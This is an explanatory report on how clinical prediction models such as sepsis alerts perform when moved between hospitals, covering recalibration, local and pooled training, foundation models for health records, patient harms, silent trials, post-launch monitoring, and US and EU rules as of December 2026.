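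They found no guidance on updating neural networks. The usual equivalent of refitting for these models is fine-tuning, in which the hospital continues training the existing network on local patients, in small steps so that the network keeps most of what it has learned. Sometimes the hospital retrains only the final layer. Training a new network from scratch discards the old weights and requires the most data.

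A hospital can also combine two models. Pike used 10,909 eICU patients to learn how to weight two models, one that used the timing and frequency of measurements and one that did not. The combination predicted death slightly better than the first model did after recalibration, and its advantage tripled when Pike deleted three-quarters of the measurements.

### How much the smaller changes recover

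Yang, Soltan and Clifton (*Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings*, 2022) compared several of these remedies at four English hospital groups. They trained small neural networks to detect covid-19 in emergency patients from blood tests and vital signs, aiming for a sensitivity of 0.85. The table shows the average results of the three models from the other groups.

| Hospital group | Covid-19 cases in test | Sensitivity, unchanged | Sensitivity, new threshold | AUROC, unchanged | AUROC, fine-tuned | AUROC, built locally |
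|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 2,012 | 0.757 | 0.804 | 0.866 | 0.873 | 0.878 |
| Portsmouth | 384 | 0.672 | 0.792 | 0.869 | 0.889 | 0.902 |
| Birmingham | 91 | 0.710 | 0.883 | 0.860 | 0.870 | 0.893 |
| Bedfordshire | 29 | 0.862 | 0.862 | 0.915 | 0.925 | 0.902 |

A new threshold recovered most of the lost sensitivity at Portsmouth and all of it at Birmingham. Fine-tuning raised AUROC by 0.02 at most. Models built locally did slightly better than fine-tuned ones at the three larger hospital groups, but fine-tuning used only half of the local training patients. Bedfordshire's test set is too small to distinguish the methods, since a sensitivity of 0.862 there means detecting 25 of 29 cases.

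The remedies did much worse in a study of blood pressure. *When Validation Fails* (Azam and Singh, 2025) describes a model that estimates intensive-care patients' average blood pressure from their other measurements. Azam and Singh trained it on 7,167 stays in MIMIC-III and tested it on 1,060 in eICU. Because blood pressure is a number rather than a yes-or-no outcome, they scored the model by R², the share of the variation it explains. A perfect model scores 1, one that predicts the average for everyone scores 0, and one less accurate than that scores below 0.

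For systolic pressure, R² fell from 0.248 in Boston to −0.024 in eICU. With only the 16 variables that both databases record well, it fell from 0.214 to −0.115. When Azam and Singh tested remedies, recalibration raised R² from −0.170 to 0.024, but the model was still almost useless. Reweighting, which gives more weight in training to Boston patients who resemble those in eICU, gave an R² of −0.141.

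They conclude that the barriers between hospitals are fundamental, but the recalibration result is weak evidence for this. They fitted the correction to Boston patients, so it could not account for how eICU differs. A correction fitted to eICU patients could hardly have scored much below 0, because it could have predicted the local average, and nobody knows how much better it would have done. The reweighting result is more informative. Reweighting can correct only for a different mix of patients, P(x), so its failure suggests that the link between the measurements and blood pressure differs between the databases. The biggest difference between the databases was how often staff took measurements.

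### Training one pipeline at each hospital

Sun and colleagues, most of whom work for the software company Dedalus, moved the training procedure between hospitals, rather than a trained model. Their tool runs at the hospital, so developers don't need a copy of the hospital's records. It checks the data for abnormalities, trains separate models for delirium, sepsis and kidney injury, and tests each against preset criteria before staff can use it.

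*Machine Learning–Based Prediction Models for Different Clinical Risks in Different Hospitals* (2022) describes prediction models in live use at three German hospitals. The models all took inputs in the same format, so the researchers could rerun one hospital's live predictions with another hospital's model. At discharge, the average AUROC was 0.942 for a hospital's own models and 0.863 for models from another hospital. The largest drop, 0.205, came from moving a kidney injury model from a heart centre to a hospital in Stuttgart.

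Local training clearly helped, but these figures may overstate the benefit. The labels came from discharge codes, so a local model also learns that hospital's coding habits. The record is also most complete at discharge, and the local models' average AUROC was only 0.831 at the end of the first day.

Local training may matter most when the outcome depends on the hospital. *External evaluation of the Dynamic Criticality Index* tested models that predict whether a child in hospital will need intensive care. The models had done very well on data from many institutions but did much worse at one hospital. When the researchers trained new models at that hospital with the same method and variables, performance was excellent. They note that a transfer to intensive care depends on free beds, staffing and local protocols as well as on how ill the child is.

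### Training on many hospitals at once

A developer can also train one model on several hospitals, hoping it will work at others without local changes. Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023), in *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, tested this with 311,400 intensive-care stays from four databases: MIMIC-IV, eICU, one from Amsterdam and one from Switzerland. They trained neural networks on three databases and tested them on the fourth. For each outcome, the table shows the databases where locally trained models scored highest and lowest.

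| Outcome | Tested on | AUROC, trained there | AUROC, trained on the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | MIMIC-IV | 0.861 | 0.833 |
| Death | Switzerland | 0.842 | 0.791 |
| Kidney injury | Amsterdam | 0.885 | 0.856 |
| Kidney injury | Switzerland | 0.826 | 0.683 |
| Sepsis | MIMIC-IV | 0.816 | 0.787 |
| Sepsis | eICU | 0.741 | 0.711 |

Locally trained models performed better every time, usually by about 0.03. The pooled models roughly matched the best model from any single outside database. This helps because a hospital can't know in advance which outside model will suit it, and a poor choice lowered performance by as much as 0.21. Models trained on all four databases, including the one used for testing, generally did as well as local models or better. Pooling narrows the gap, but a hospital with plenty of data still gains from including its own patients.

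The pooled models also often overestimated risk, so a hospital would have to recalibrate them. Five algorithms designed to make models transfer better gave no consistent benefit. One raised the AUROC for kidney injury in Switzerland from 0.683 to 0.754 but lowered it in eICU from 0.804 to 0.656.

Training on more hospitals might close the gap further. Rockenschaub and colleagues suggest that eICU, with its 208 hospitals, is varied enough for almost any test hospital to have a similar one in the training data. This would explain why models moved between US regions in eICU lost almost no performance. In the English covid-19 study, however, a model trained on all four hospital groups had a lower AUROC than the unchanged single-group models at three of the four groups. The researchers had scaled the pooled training data as one set and each group's test data separately, which may have lowered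 the pooled model's AUROC.

Pooling also requires hospitals willing to share their data. *A Roadmap for Boosting Model Generalizability for Predicting Hospital Encounters for Asthma* reports that health systems seldom share raw records and that research networks share only some variables.

### Foundation models for health records

A foundation model for health records learns from the coded histories of very large numbers of patients, without outcome labels, often by predicting the next event in each history. Hospitals can reuse it for many tasks. Developers can share the trained model without sharing the patient records, although the model may still raise privacy concerns.

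In *A Multi-Center Study on the Adaptability of a Shared Foundation Model*, Guo, Fries and colleagues (2023) applied a model pretrained on 2.57 million Stanford patients to data from a children's hospital in Toronto (SickKids) and to the Boston data in MIMIC-IV. They first used the unchanged model to turn each patient's history into a list of numbers, and trained a logistic regression on those numbers. They then continued the pretraining on local records. The table gives the mean AUROC over eight tasks, such as predicting death, a long stay or severe anaemia.

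| Model | SickKids | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees trained on all local data | 0.855 | 0.807 |
| Stanford model with a local logistic regression | 0.880 | 0.828 |
| The same after further pretraining on local records | 0.901 | 0.848 |

The first improvement could be due to chance, but the second is statistically significant. After the further pretraining, 128 labelled patients were enough to match the decision trees trained on all the local data. A hospital would need more than 128, because Guo and colleagues tuned each model on a full validation set of roughly 6,000 patients at each site.

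Half of the 128 patients had the outcome, far more than in practice, so the raw predicted risks were much too high. Guo and colleagues corrected them with the odds formula above, using 50% as the old share. For an outcome that 5% of patients have, a raw prediction of 50% becomes 5%.

With further pretraining, the model performed as well as a foundation model built entirely on local records, while using 60% to 90% fewer patients. The further pretraining still used about 116,000 patients in Boston and 160,000 in Toronto, so a small hospital could train the logistic regression but probably couldn't continue the pretraining.

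Foundation models can transfer to new hospitals to some extent without local training. *Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction* (2026) applied a New York model to Stanford patients without further training. The model performed about as well as locally trained models on some diagnoses, but the local models did better when they had enough labelled patients. Differences between Stanford's and New York's coding made the task harder.

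Training a model on broad data may matter more than developing it locally. *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025) compared a model pretrained across health systems with Stanford's own, using Stanford patients and a small number of labelled examples. The outside model had the higher AUROC in nearly every comparison.

Some gains from adaptation are small. *Bridging the EHR Divide* (2026) pretrained a model on Taiwanese records and then trained it to predict readmission in MIMIC-IV. The model's AUROC was 0.633, compared with 0.637 after pretraining on MIMIC-IV and 0.625 with no pretraining. *Multi-lingual Multi-institutional Electronic Health Record based Predictive Model* (2026) converted intensive-care records into English text to avoid matching variables by hand. After fine-tuning on all the local data, the transferred models came close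 to locally trained ones but did not clearly beat them.

A model that ranks patients well can still be poorly calibrated. *FoMoH* (2025) compared foundation models with traditional methods on records from Columbia University and MIMIC-IV. The best foundation models ranked patients better than traditional methods but were worse calibrated when labelled patients were few. A hospital with little data would need to recalibrate, which also takes labelled patients.

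The largest models come from Epic, whose Cosmos database combines records from 310 health systems. In *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 118 million patients. To predict the risk of an event, the model simulates many possible futures for a patient and calculates the share that contain the event. Across 78 tasks, it generally matched or beat models trained for each task. Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues (2026) describe its successor in *Curiosity-0826-4B*. The newer model also covers children and deaths. It predicted readmission with an AUROC of 0.799, compared with 0.772 for the earlier model and 0.719 for a model trained only for that task.

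These results show how well the models work across Cosmos as a whole, not at a hospital left out of it. The comparison models were also trained on Cosmos, so the studies don't show whether a hospital would do better with a model trained on its own patients. Nagarathnam and colleagues call for checks of local calibration and of performance in new settings. Epic offers tools built on Cosmos only to health systems that contribute data, so many hospitals that use such a model will have supplied some of its training data, and testing it there would not be external validation.

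### The cost of a local model

Each of these changes, even a new intercept, produces an untested model, so the hospital has to test it on patients whose records it did not use to make the change. The original model's results elsewhere are still some evidence of how well the new version ranks patients if the hospital only recalibrates it, but much weaker evidence if the hospital refits or fine-tunes it. ClinicLLM and the second version of Epic's sepsis model were both trained further on local records, so they needed a separate test at each hospital.

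Adapting a model can become a permanent task, as some teams update theirs every year, or continuously, to keep up with changes in care. Binuya and colleagues found little guidance on such updating and no framework for validating a model that keeps changing.

Money and staff time limit local training too. Three Dutch hospitals use an intensive-care readmission model trained on their own records, and *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* describes setting it up at each hospital as slow and costly. Hospitals with little data may not reach the performance they want. For them, Bohlen and colleagues recommend simple models trained locally. They found that outside models or data help only when local data are scarce or missing.

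In the two-hospital example from the first section, Hospital B has 200 sepsis cases among 10,000 patients. If it uses 100 cases to correct the intercept and slope and the other 100 to test the result, it just meets the older minimum for a validation study, but it has too few cases to fine-tune a large model and test that as well. A hospital a tenth of the size, with 20 cases a year, would need ten years of records for the same recalibration and test, and the patients in its oldest records might no longer resemble the ones it treats now.

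## Consequences for patients, and the evidence needed before use

A small hospital that would need ten years of records to test a model may use it without testing it. Whether the model's errors harm patients depends on how staff act on its predictions, and researchers measure staff responses far less often than AUROC.

### How errors reach patients

A missed alert harms a patient only if staff also fail to recognise the illness in time. In a hypothetical example, a sepsis model catches 80% of cases at the hospital that built it and 60% at a new hospital with 200 cases a year. The new hospital then has 40 more unflagged patients a year than it expected. If doctors recognise 85% of them in time without the alert, six get late treatment. If the delay raises each patient's risk of death by five percentage points, the hospital can expect about one extra death every three years. If doctors have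 come to rely on the alert and recognise only half of the 40 in time, it can expect one extra death a year. Of these figures, a validation study would measure only the fall in sensitivity.

False alarms do harm by using up staff time and attention. At hospital A in the first section, about one alert in four was for a real case, and at hospital B about one in eleven. Suppose nurses at A follow up 90% of alerts, while nurses at B, after months of false alarms, follow up half. Nurses would then respond to alerts for 54% of A's sepsis patients and 30% of B's, even though the model's sensitivity is 60% at both. If each check takes ten minutes, B's nurses would spend about 108 hours a year on the alerts they follow up.

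When a model overestimates risk, doctors treat people who don't need treatment. If a model predicts twice the true odds for every patient and doctors treat at a predicted risk of 10% or more, they will treat everyone whose true risk is above 5.3%. For sepsis, that could mean unnecessary blood cultures and antibiotics. Overestimation can also lead doctors to withhold treatment. For example, EuroSCORE's predictions of death became far too high, and a surgeon who still trusted them might have refused to operate on someone who would have benefited.

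Patients from groups that were rare in the training data may get worse predictions, and an overall AUROC can hide this, as it hid the gaps between ethnic groups in the eICU hospitals. Patients at small hospitals may also get worse predictions, and these hospitals are less able to detect the problem because they have few cases. If a model catches 12 of a hospital's 20 sepsis cases in a year, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 36% to 81%.

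Researchers infer most of these harms from error rates. They have documented the burden on staff, as when Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in 2020 after nurses complained. Harm to patients is harder to show because nobody knows what would have happened to them with a better model. The Michigan test of Epic's first sepsis model measured missed cases and late antibiotics, but could not measure how many deaths an accurate alert would have prevented.

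One of the best-documented cases of harm to a group came from a badly chosen label. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied a commercial model that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The model predicted healthcare costs as a stand-in for illness. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Correcting the disparity would have raised the proportion of Black patients among those selected for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%. The model predicted costs accurately for both groups, so a validation study that used costs as the outcome would have missed the problem.

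### Predictions that change the outcome

Using a model can distort later evaluations of it. In an invented example, a well-calibrated model flags 100 of 1,000 patients, who each have a 40% risk of becoming seriously ill, while the other 900 each have a 4% risk. Staff respond to the alerts by treating the flagged patients early and prevent half of their illnesses. Only about 20% of the flagged patients then become seriously ill, so the model appears to overestimate their risk.

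| | Staff don't see the scores | Staff act on the alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who become ill | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Other patients who become ill | 36 of 900 | 36 of 900 |
| PPV | 40% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 53% | 36% |
| Illnesses predicted and observed | 76 and 76 | 76 and 56 |
| AUROC | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The model has prevented 20 illnesses, but every measure of its accuracy has worsened. Van Calster and colleagues call this a particularly difficult problem because the predictions describe what would happen without the model's influence, which nobody can observe any more.

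A hospital that responds by recalibrating the model could make things worse. The flagged patients' predicted risk would fall to 20%, so none of them would trigger an alert set at 25%. Staff would stop treating these patients early, and the 20 illnesses that early treatment had been preventing would occur again.

The bias can also inflate measured accuracy, as when a live sepsis alert prompts the antibiotic order that the sepsis label requires. Predictions of death carry a greater danger. If doctors withhold intensive treatment because a model predicts a poor outcome, the patient may die as a result, and the model would then look accurate in later tests.

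The most reliable remedy is to hide the alerts for a random sample of patients and measure accuracy in that group. Some clinicians will object to withholding a warning that might help, though the objection is weaker when nobody yet knows whether the alerts help. The method also needs many patients. If hospital B hid the alerts for 10% of its patients, the sample would include only about 20 sepsis cases a year. A less demanding option is to record what staff did after each alert, so analysts can at least separate the patients whose treatment changed from the rest.

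### What happened when hospitals used alerts

*Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) describes a children's health system that bought a sepsis model and adapted it to its workflow. When a child's score passed the threshold in either of two emergency departments, an alert interrupted the nurse, and clinicians called a short team meeting about the child. The researchers compared visits from before and after the launch, covering January 2021 to April 2024.

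| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 268,102 | 331,061 |
| Sepsis cases | 741 (0.28%) | 1,114 (0.34%) |
| Mean time to first antibiotic | 112 minutes | 102 minutes |
| Deaths within 30 days, among sepsis cases | 45 (6.1%) | 52 (4.7%) |
| Sepsis patients admitted to intensive care | 87% | 84% |

The model was less accurate than the vendor had reported once the researchers accounted for the threshold and timing of alerts in practice. Even so, children received their first dose of intravenous fluid 16.7 minutes sooner on average (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 31.8), and the antibiotic result was borderline statistically significant.

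The fall in deaths could easily be due to chance, since the confidence interval runs from a drop of about 3.5 percentage points to a rise of 0.7. To detect a difference of this size reliably, a study would need about 4,000 sepsis cases in each period, which would take these two departments about 14 years. The share of visits with sepsis also rose by a fifth. If the alert led staff to recognise milder cases, the death rate among recognised cases would fall even if no child did better. The study had no comparison group, so other changes in care during those years could also have contributed.

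Studies of adults have been larger. Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022), in *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes*, followed 590,736 patients at five US hospitals that used TREWS, a machine-learning sepsis alert, and analysed 6,877 with sepsis whose alert came before antibiotics. After adjustment for severity, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest. Because all of these patients had an alert, the comparison can't show how many would have died without one. Clinicians may also respond faster to patients whose illness is obvious and easier to treat, which could explain part of the difference.

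A randomised trial avoids this problem. In *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*, Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues (2024) switched on an alert in 45 Saudi hospital wards in random order. Among 60,055 patients, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with the alert, after adjustment. The alert used a simple rule based on breathing rate, blood pressure and alertness. The trial is strong evidence that prompting staff to look at a patient can save lives, but it doesn't show that a more complicated model would do better, or that a model would help at a hospital where it ranks patients badly.

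Evidence of this quality is rare. Xu, Veillard and Kong (2026), in *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, reviewed 275 publications on AI in healthcare. Only 13 (4.7%) recorded any measure of workflow or care processes, 20 (7.3%) analysed subgroups or equity, and few paid attention to monitoring after launch. The reviewers gave priority to publications whose titles or abstracts mentioned prospective evaluation, implementation or economic value, or that reviewed other studies, so the share of studies on real use is probably even smaller in the wider literature.

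### Standards for reporting and judging studies

Two standards help readers judge a published model. TRIPOD+AI (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is a 27-item checklist of what a paper should report, including where the data came from, how researchers handled missing values, how the test patients differed from the development patients, how others can obtain the model, and fairness between groups of patients. PROBAST+AI (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for judging whether the study was sound. It has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they tested it, grouped under patients and data, predictors, outcome and analysis. A paper can meet every item of TRIPOD+AI and still describe a badly biased study, such as one whose model used billing codes from the same stay, if it reports this openly.

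In *Prediction Models for In-Hospital Delirium Using Routinely Collected Electronic Health Record Data*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) assessed 29 studies with the original version of PROBAST. They judged the risk of bias low in 8, unclear in 10 and high in 11, mainly because of faults in the analysis. AUROC in internal validation ranged from 0.77 to 0.97 across the 24 studies that reported it, but only 12 studies reported AUROC on external data and 15 reported calibration. Three tested whether using the model would lead to better decisions than treating everyone alike. They conclude that no delirium model is ready for routine use, even though many rank patients well.

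### The dispute over required evidence

Many researchers and journals treat external validation as a condition for publishing or using a model. It protects hospitals against faults that developers cannot see in their own data, and it costs far less than leaving every buyer to discover them. Hundreds of hospitals used Epic's first sepsis model before the Michigan study appeared. A published test at a few unrelated hospitals before the launch could have warned all of them. Xu and colleagues want health systems and regulators to require external validation on patients followed forward in time. MLO's *Nature editorial calls for scientific evidence validating medical AI* summarises a *Nature Medicine* editorial that goes further, calling for AI to meet the same standard of evidence as drugs.

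The comparison with drugs is imperfect because a tablet has the same ingredients in every hospital, while a model's inputs depend on local tests, devices and habits. Sperrin and colleagues therefore want each validation to match the setting where staff will use the model, as in their example of the Manchester heart attack model. La Roi-Teeuw, van Royen and colleagues argue in *Don't be misled* (2024) that external validation is often neither sufficient nor necessary before use. A hospital that builds a model for its own wards and tests it properly on its later patients gains little from learning how it performs in another country. Journals that demand external validation can also encourage selective reporting, as discussed earlier.

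The most radical position is that hospitals should stop relying on external validation altogether. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, propose that each hospital test a model on its own patients before launch and repeat the test regularly afterwards. They make four main points:

- Researchers usually choose external datasets because they are available, so the datasets seldom represent the hospitals that will use the model.
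- Many models use operational inputs, such as which tests staff ordered. A readmission model that worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai ought to arouse suspicion, because care differs so much between them.
- Companies sell one model to many hospitals, and good results on a few datasets can't establish how it will do at all of them.
- A model's usefulness depends on how staff respond to it, which varies between hospitals and can be measured only where they use it.

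They borrow the idea from the software industry, where teams routinely monitor and retrain models after launch. They see Epic's decision to tune its sepsis model to each hospital as implicit acceptance of the same principle.

Youssef and colleagues show that external validation alone can't justify using a model, but it can still help a hospital choose which models to test. A hospital considering ten sepsis models can't run all ten on its wards, and results from elsewhere are the best way to shorten the list. Repeated local testing also has a problem that Youssef and colleagues don't discuss. Once a model is in use, staff act on its predictions and can change the outcomes, so every test after launch measures the model and the staff's response together.

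Local and external validation also overlap. Michigan's researchers tested Epic's model on their own patients, so the study was a local validation for Michigan and also showed other hospitals how the model performs at a place that didn't build it. If hospitals published their local results, using the same outcome definition and scoring method, they would together produce the wide external evidence that Van Calster and colleagues ask for. Few hospitals currently have a reason to publish them, and a vendor may prefer that they don't.

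The practical objection to local validation is that many hospitals can't do it. They may have too few cases, nobody who can extract the data, or no statistician to analyse it. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own patients and 44% for bias. Hospitals with high operating margins and those in a larger system were more likely to test.

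In the 2024 survey, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI and about four in five of those had checked its accuracy, according to a federal data brief. The hospitals reported this themselves, and a check could have been anything from a full validation to a look at a vendor's dashboard. The hospitals least able to test a model are also likely to differ most from those that built it. They need outside evidence most, which is a strong reason to keep external validation. Larger neighbouring hospitals or state agencies could also run tests for them.

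### Running a model silently before launch

In a silent trial, a model runs on live patients while its scores stay hidden from the staff treating them. Nobody can act on the predictions, so they can't change the outcome. Dutta and colleagues tested Epic's second sepsis model this way in Boston. A hospital might proceed as follows:

1. The team fixes the model version, the alert threshold and the definition of the outcome. It also writes down the results that would stop the launch, such as a sensitivity below 50% or more than ten alerts per true case.
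2. It connects the model to the live record and checks the inputs for missing values, wrong units and delays. An archived blood test may carry the time a nurse drew the blood, although the result reached the record an hour later. A test on past records could then give the model information that it won't have in practice.
3. It stores every score with the time and the inputs used, because staff may later correct or add to the record.
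4. When enough outcomes have occurred, the team labels them by the fixed rule. Clinicians who can't see the scores check a sample of the labels against the notes.
5. The team calculates AUROC, calibration, PPV and the number of alerts per ward per shift, and breaks the results down by age, sex, ethnicity and type of ward.
6. It compares the time of each correct alert with the first sign that doctors already suspected the illness. An alert that arrives after the antibiotics is of little use, however accurate it is.
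7. It launches the model, rejects it, or adjusts it and runs another silent period.

Youssef and colleagues suggest fine-tuning the model on data from the silent period, but the hospital then needs new patients to test the adjusted version. A hospital with 20 sepsis cases a year would wait far too long for enough cases to both adjust and test the model. It would do better to rely on tests at similar hospitals and use a short silent period mainly to check that the inputs arrive correctly.

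A silent trial can't show how staff will respond to the alerts. A hospital group can find out by introducing the alerts in a few wards at a time, in random order, as the Saudi trial did. The wards still waiting serve as the comparison, and every ward eventually gets the alerts.

### Monitoring after launch

The team can check the model's inputs and number of alerts every week, without waiting months for outcomes. At hospital B, the model would flag about 25 patients a week. This number would vary by about 5 either way by chance, so a week with 40 or more should prompt an investigation. A rise of 43%, as in the first weeks of covid-19, would bring the weekly count to only about 36. Over four weeks, however, it would produce 143 alerts instead of 100, which would almost never happen by chance.

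Next, the team tracks how many alerts staff open, how many they dismiss and how quickly they treat the patient. A falling response rate can show that staff have lost trust in the model before any measure of accuracy changes. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on hospital AI, advises hospitals to record every override. Its example is a Medicare trial in which AI screens requests for treatment. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and 84% were approved after human review. Without a record of the reviews, nobody would have known how often the software was wrong.

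Every few months, once outcomes are known, the team recalculates calibration and positive predictive value, preferably on patients whose alerts it hid at random. It should agree in advance which results will lead it to recalibrate the model or switch it off, and name someone with the authority to do so at night or at a weekend. After any update from the vendor, or any change of laboratory equipment or record software, the team should run the model silently for a short time with the change in place before relying on it.

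### The rules in December 2026

US certification rules have until now helped hospitals find out how vendors tested their models. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), a federal agency, certifies health record software, and hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. Since January 2025, certified products that include a predictive tool have had to give users 31 facts about the tool, in a list often called a model card. According to Nonalgorithmic, these include the population the tool is meant for, the data it was trained on, how developers validated it, how well it performs and how they will monitor it.

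ONC is withdrawing the requirement, but developers must still supply model cards for a few more weeks. The new rule, HTI-5, takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress by GAO, the federal audit office. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that the rule also ends developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools and keep those practices up to date.

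According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC justified the change by saying that clinicians rarely opened the model cards, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule. A large majority of public comments opposed it. Some pointed out that the cards were more useful to the committees that buy and oversee software than to doctors at the bedside. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) argued in a letter that model cards reveal whether a tool might produce biased or incorrect conclusions, for instance by showing which patients its training data reflect.

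The objection about committees is stronger, because a hospital can't judge whether a validation study resembles its own patients unless it knows where the vendor did the study. Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals write the 31 items into their purchase contracts and ask for them again with every update. A large hospital group can probably insist on this. A small rural hospital has less bargaining power and less capacity to test models itself, so it may have to accept what the vendor offers.

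The FDA reviews only some of these tools. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports a clinician's decision is not a medical device if it meets certain criteria, including that the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendation. In 2022 guidance, the FDA said that time-critical alarms and risk scores for a specific condition would generally fail these criteria, which would make a sepsis alert a device. The agency issued a more permissive version in January 2026. Nonalgorithmic notes that many decision-support tools inside health records fall outside FDA review.

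For AI tools that do count as devices, FDA guidance from December 2024 lets a manufacturer include a plan for future changes in its application. The plan describes each type of update and the tests it must pass, and the manufacturer can then make those updates without a new application. The updates can differ between hospitals, so the plan gives manufacturers a legal way to do the local retraining described in the previous section. Draft guidance from January 2025 recommends that manufacturers test devices on data that are independent of the training data and representative of the intended patients.

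Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act sets the most direct requirement for data. Developers of high-risk systems must use training, validation and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative, and that take account of the geographical and functional setting where the system will be used, as far as its purpose requires. A developer who trained a sepsis model only on Boston intensive-care patients would struggle to show that the data met this requirement for general wards in Spain. Under the Act, developers must also monitor high-risk systems after launch, and the organisations using them must monitor how they operate.

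Most of these duties don't apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI in products that other EU laws already regulate from 2 August 2028 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Software that sorts emergency patients by urgency is on the Act's list of stand-alone systems. Most models that guide diagnosis or treatment are medical devices, so the later date applies to them, although they must already comply with EU medical device law.

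The amendment also widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). This could help developers check for gaps like the one between ethnic groups in the eICU hospitals, because measuring such a gap requires knowing each patient's group.
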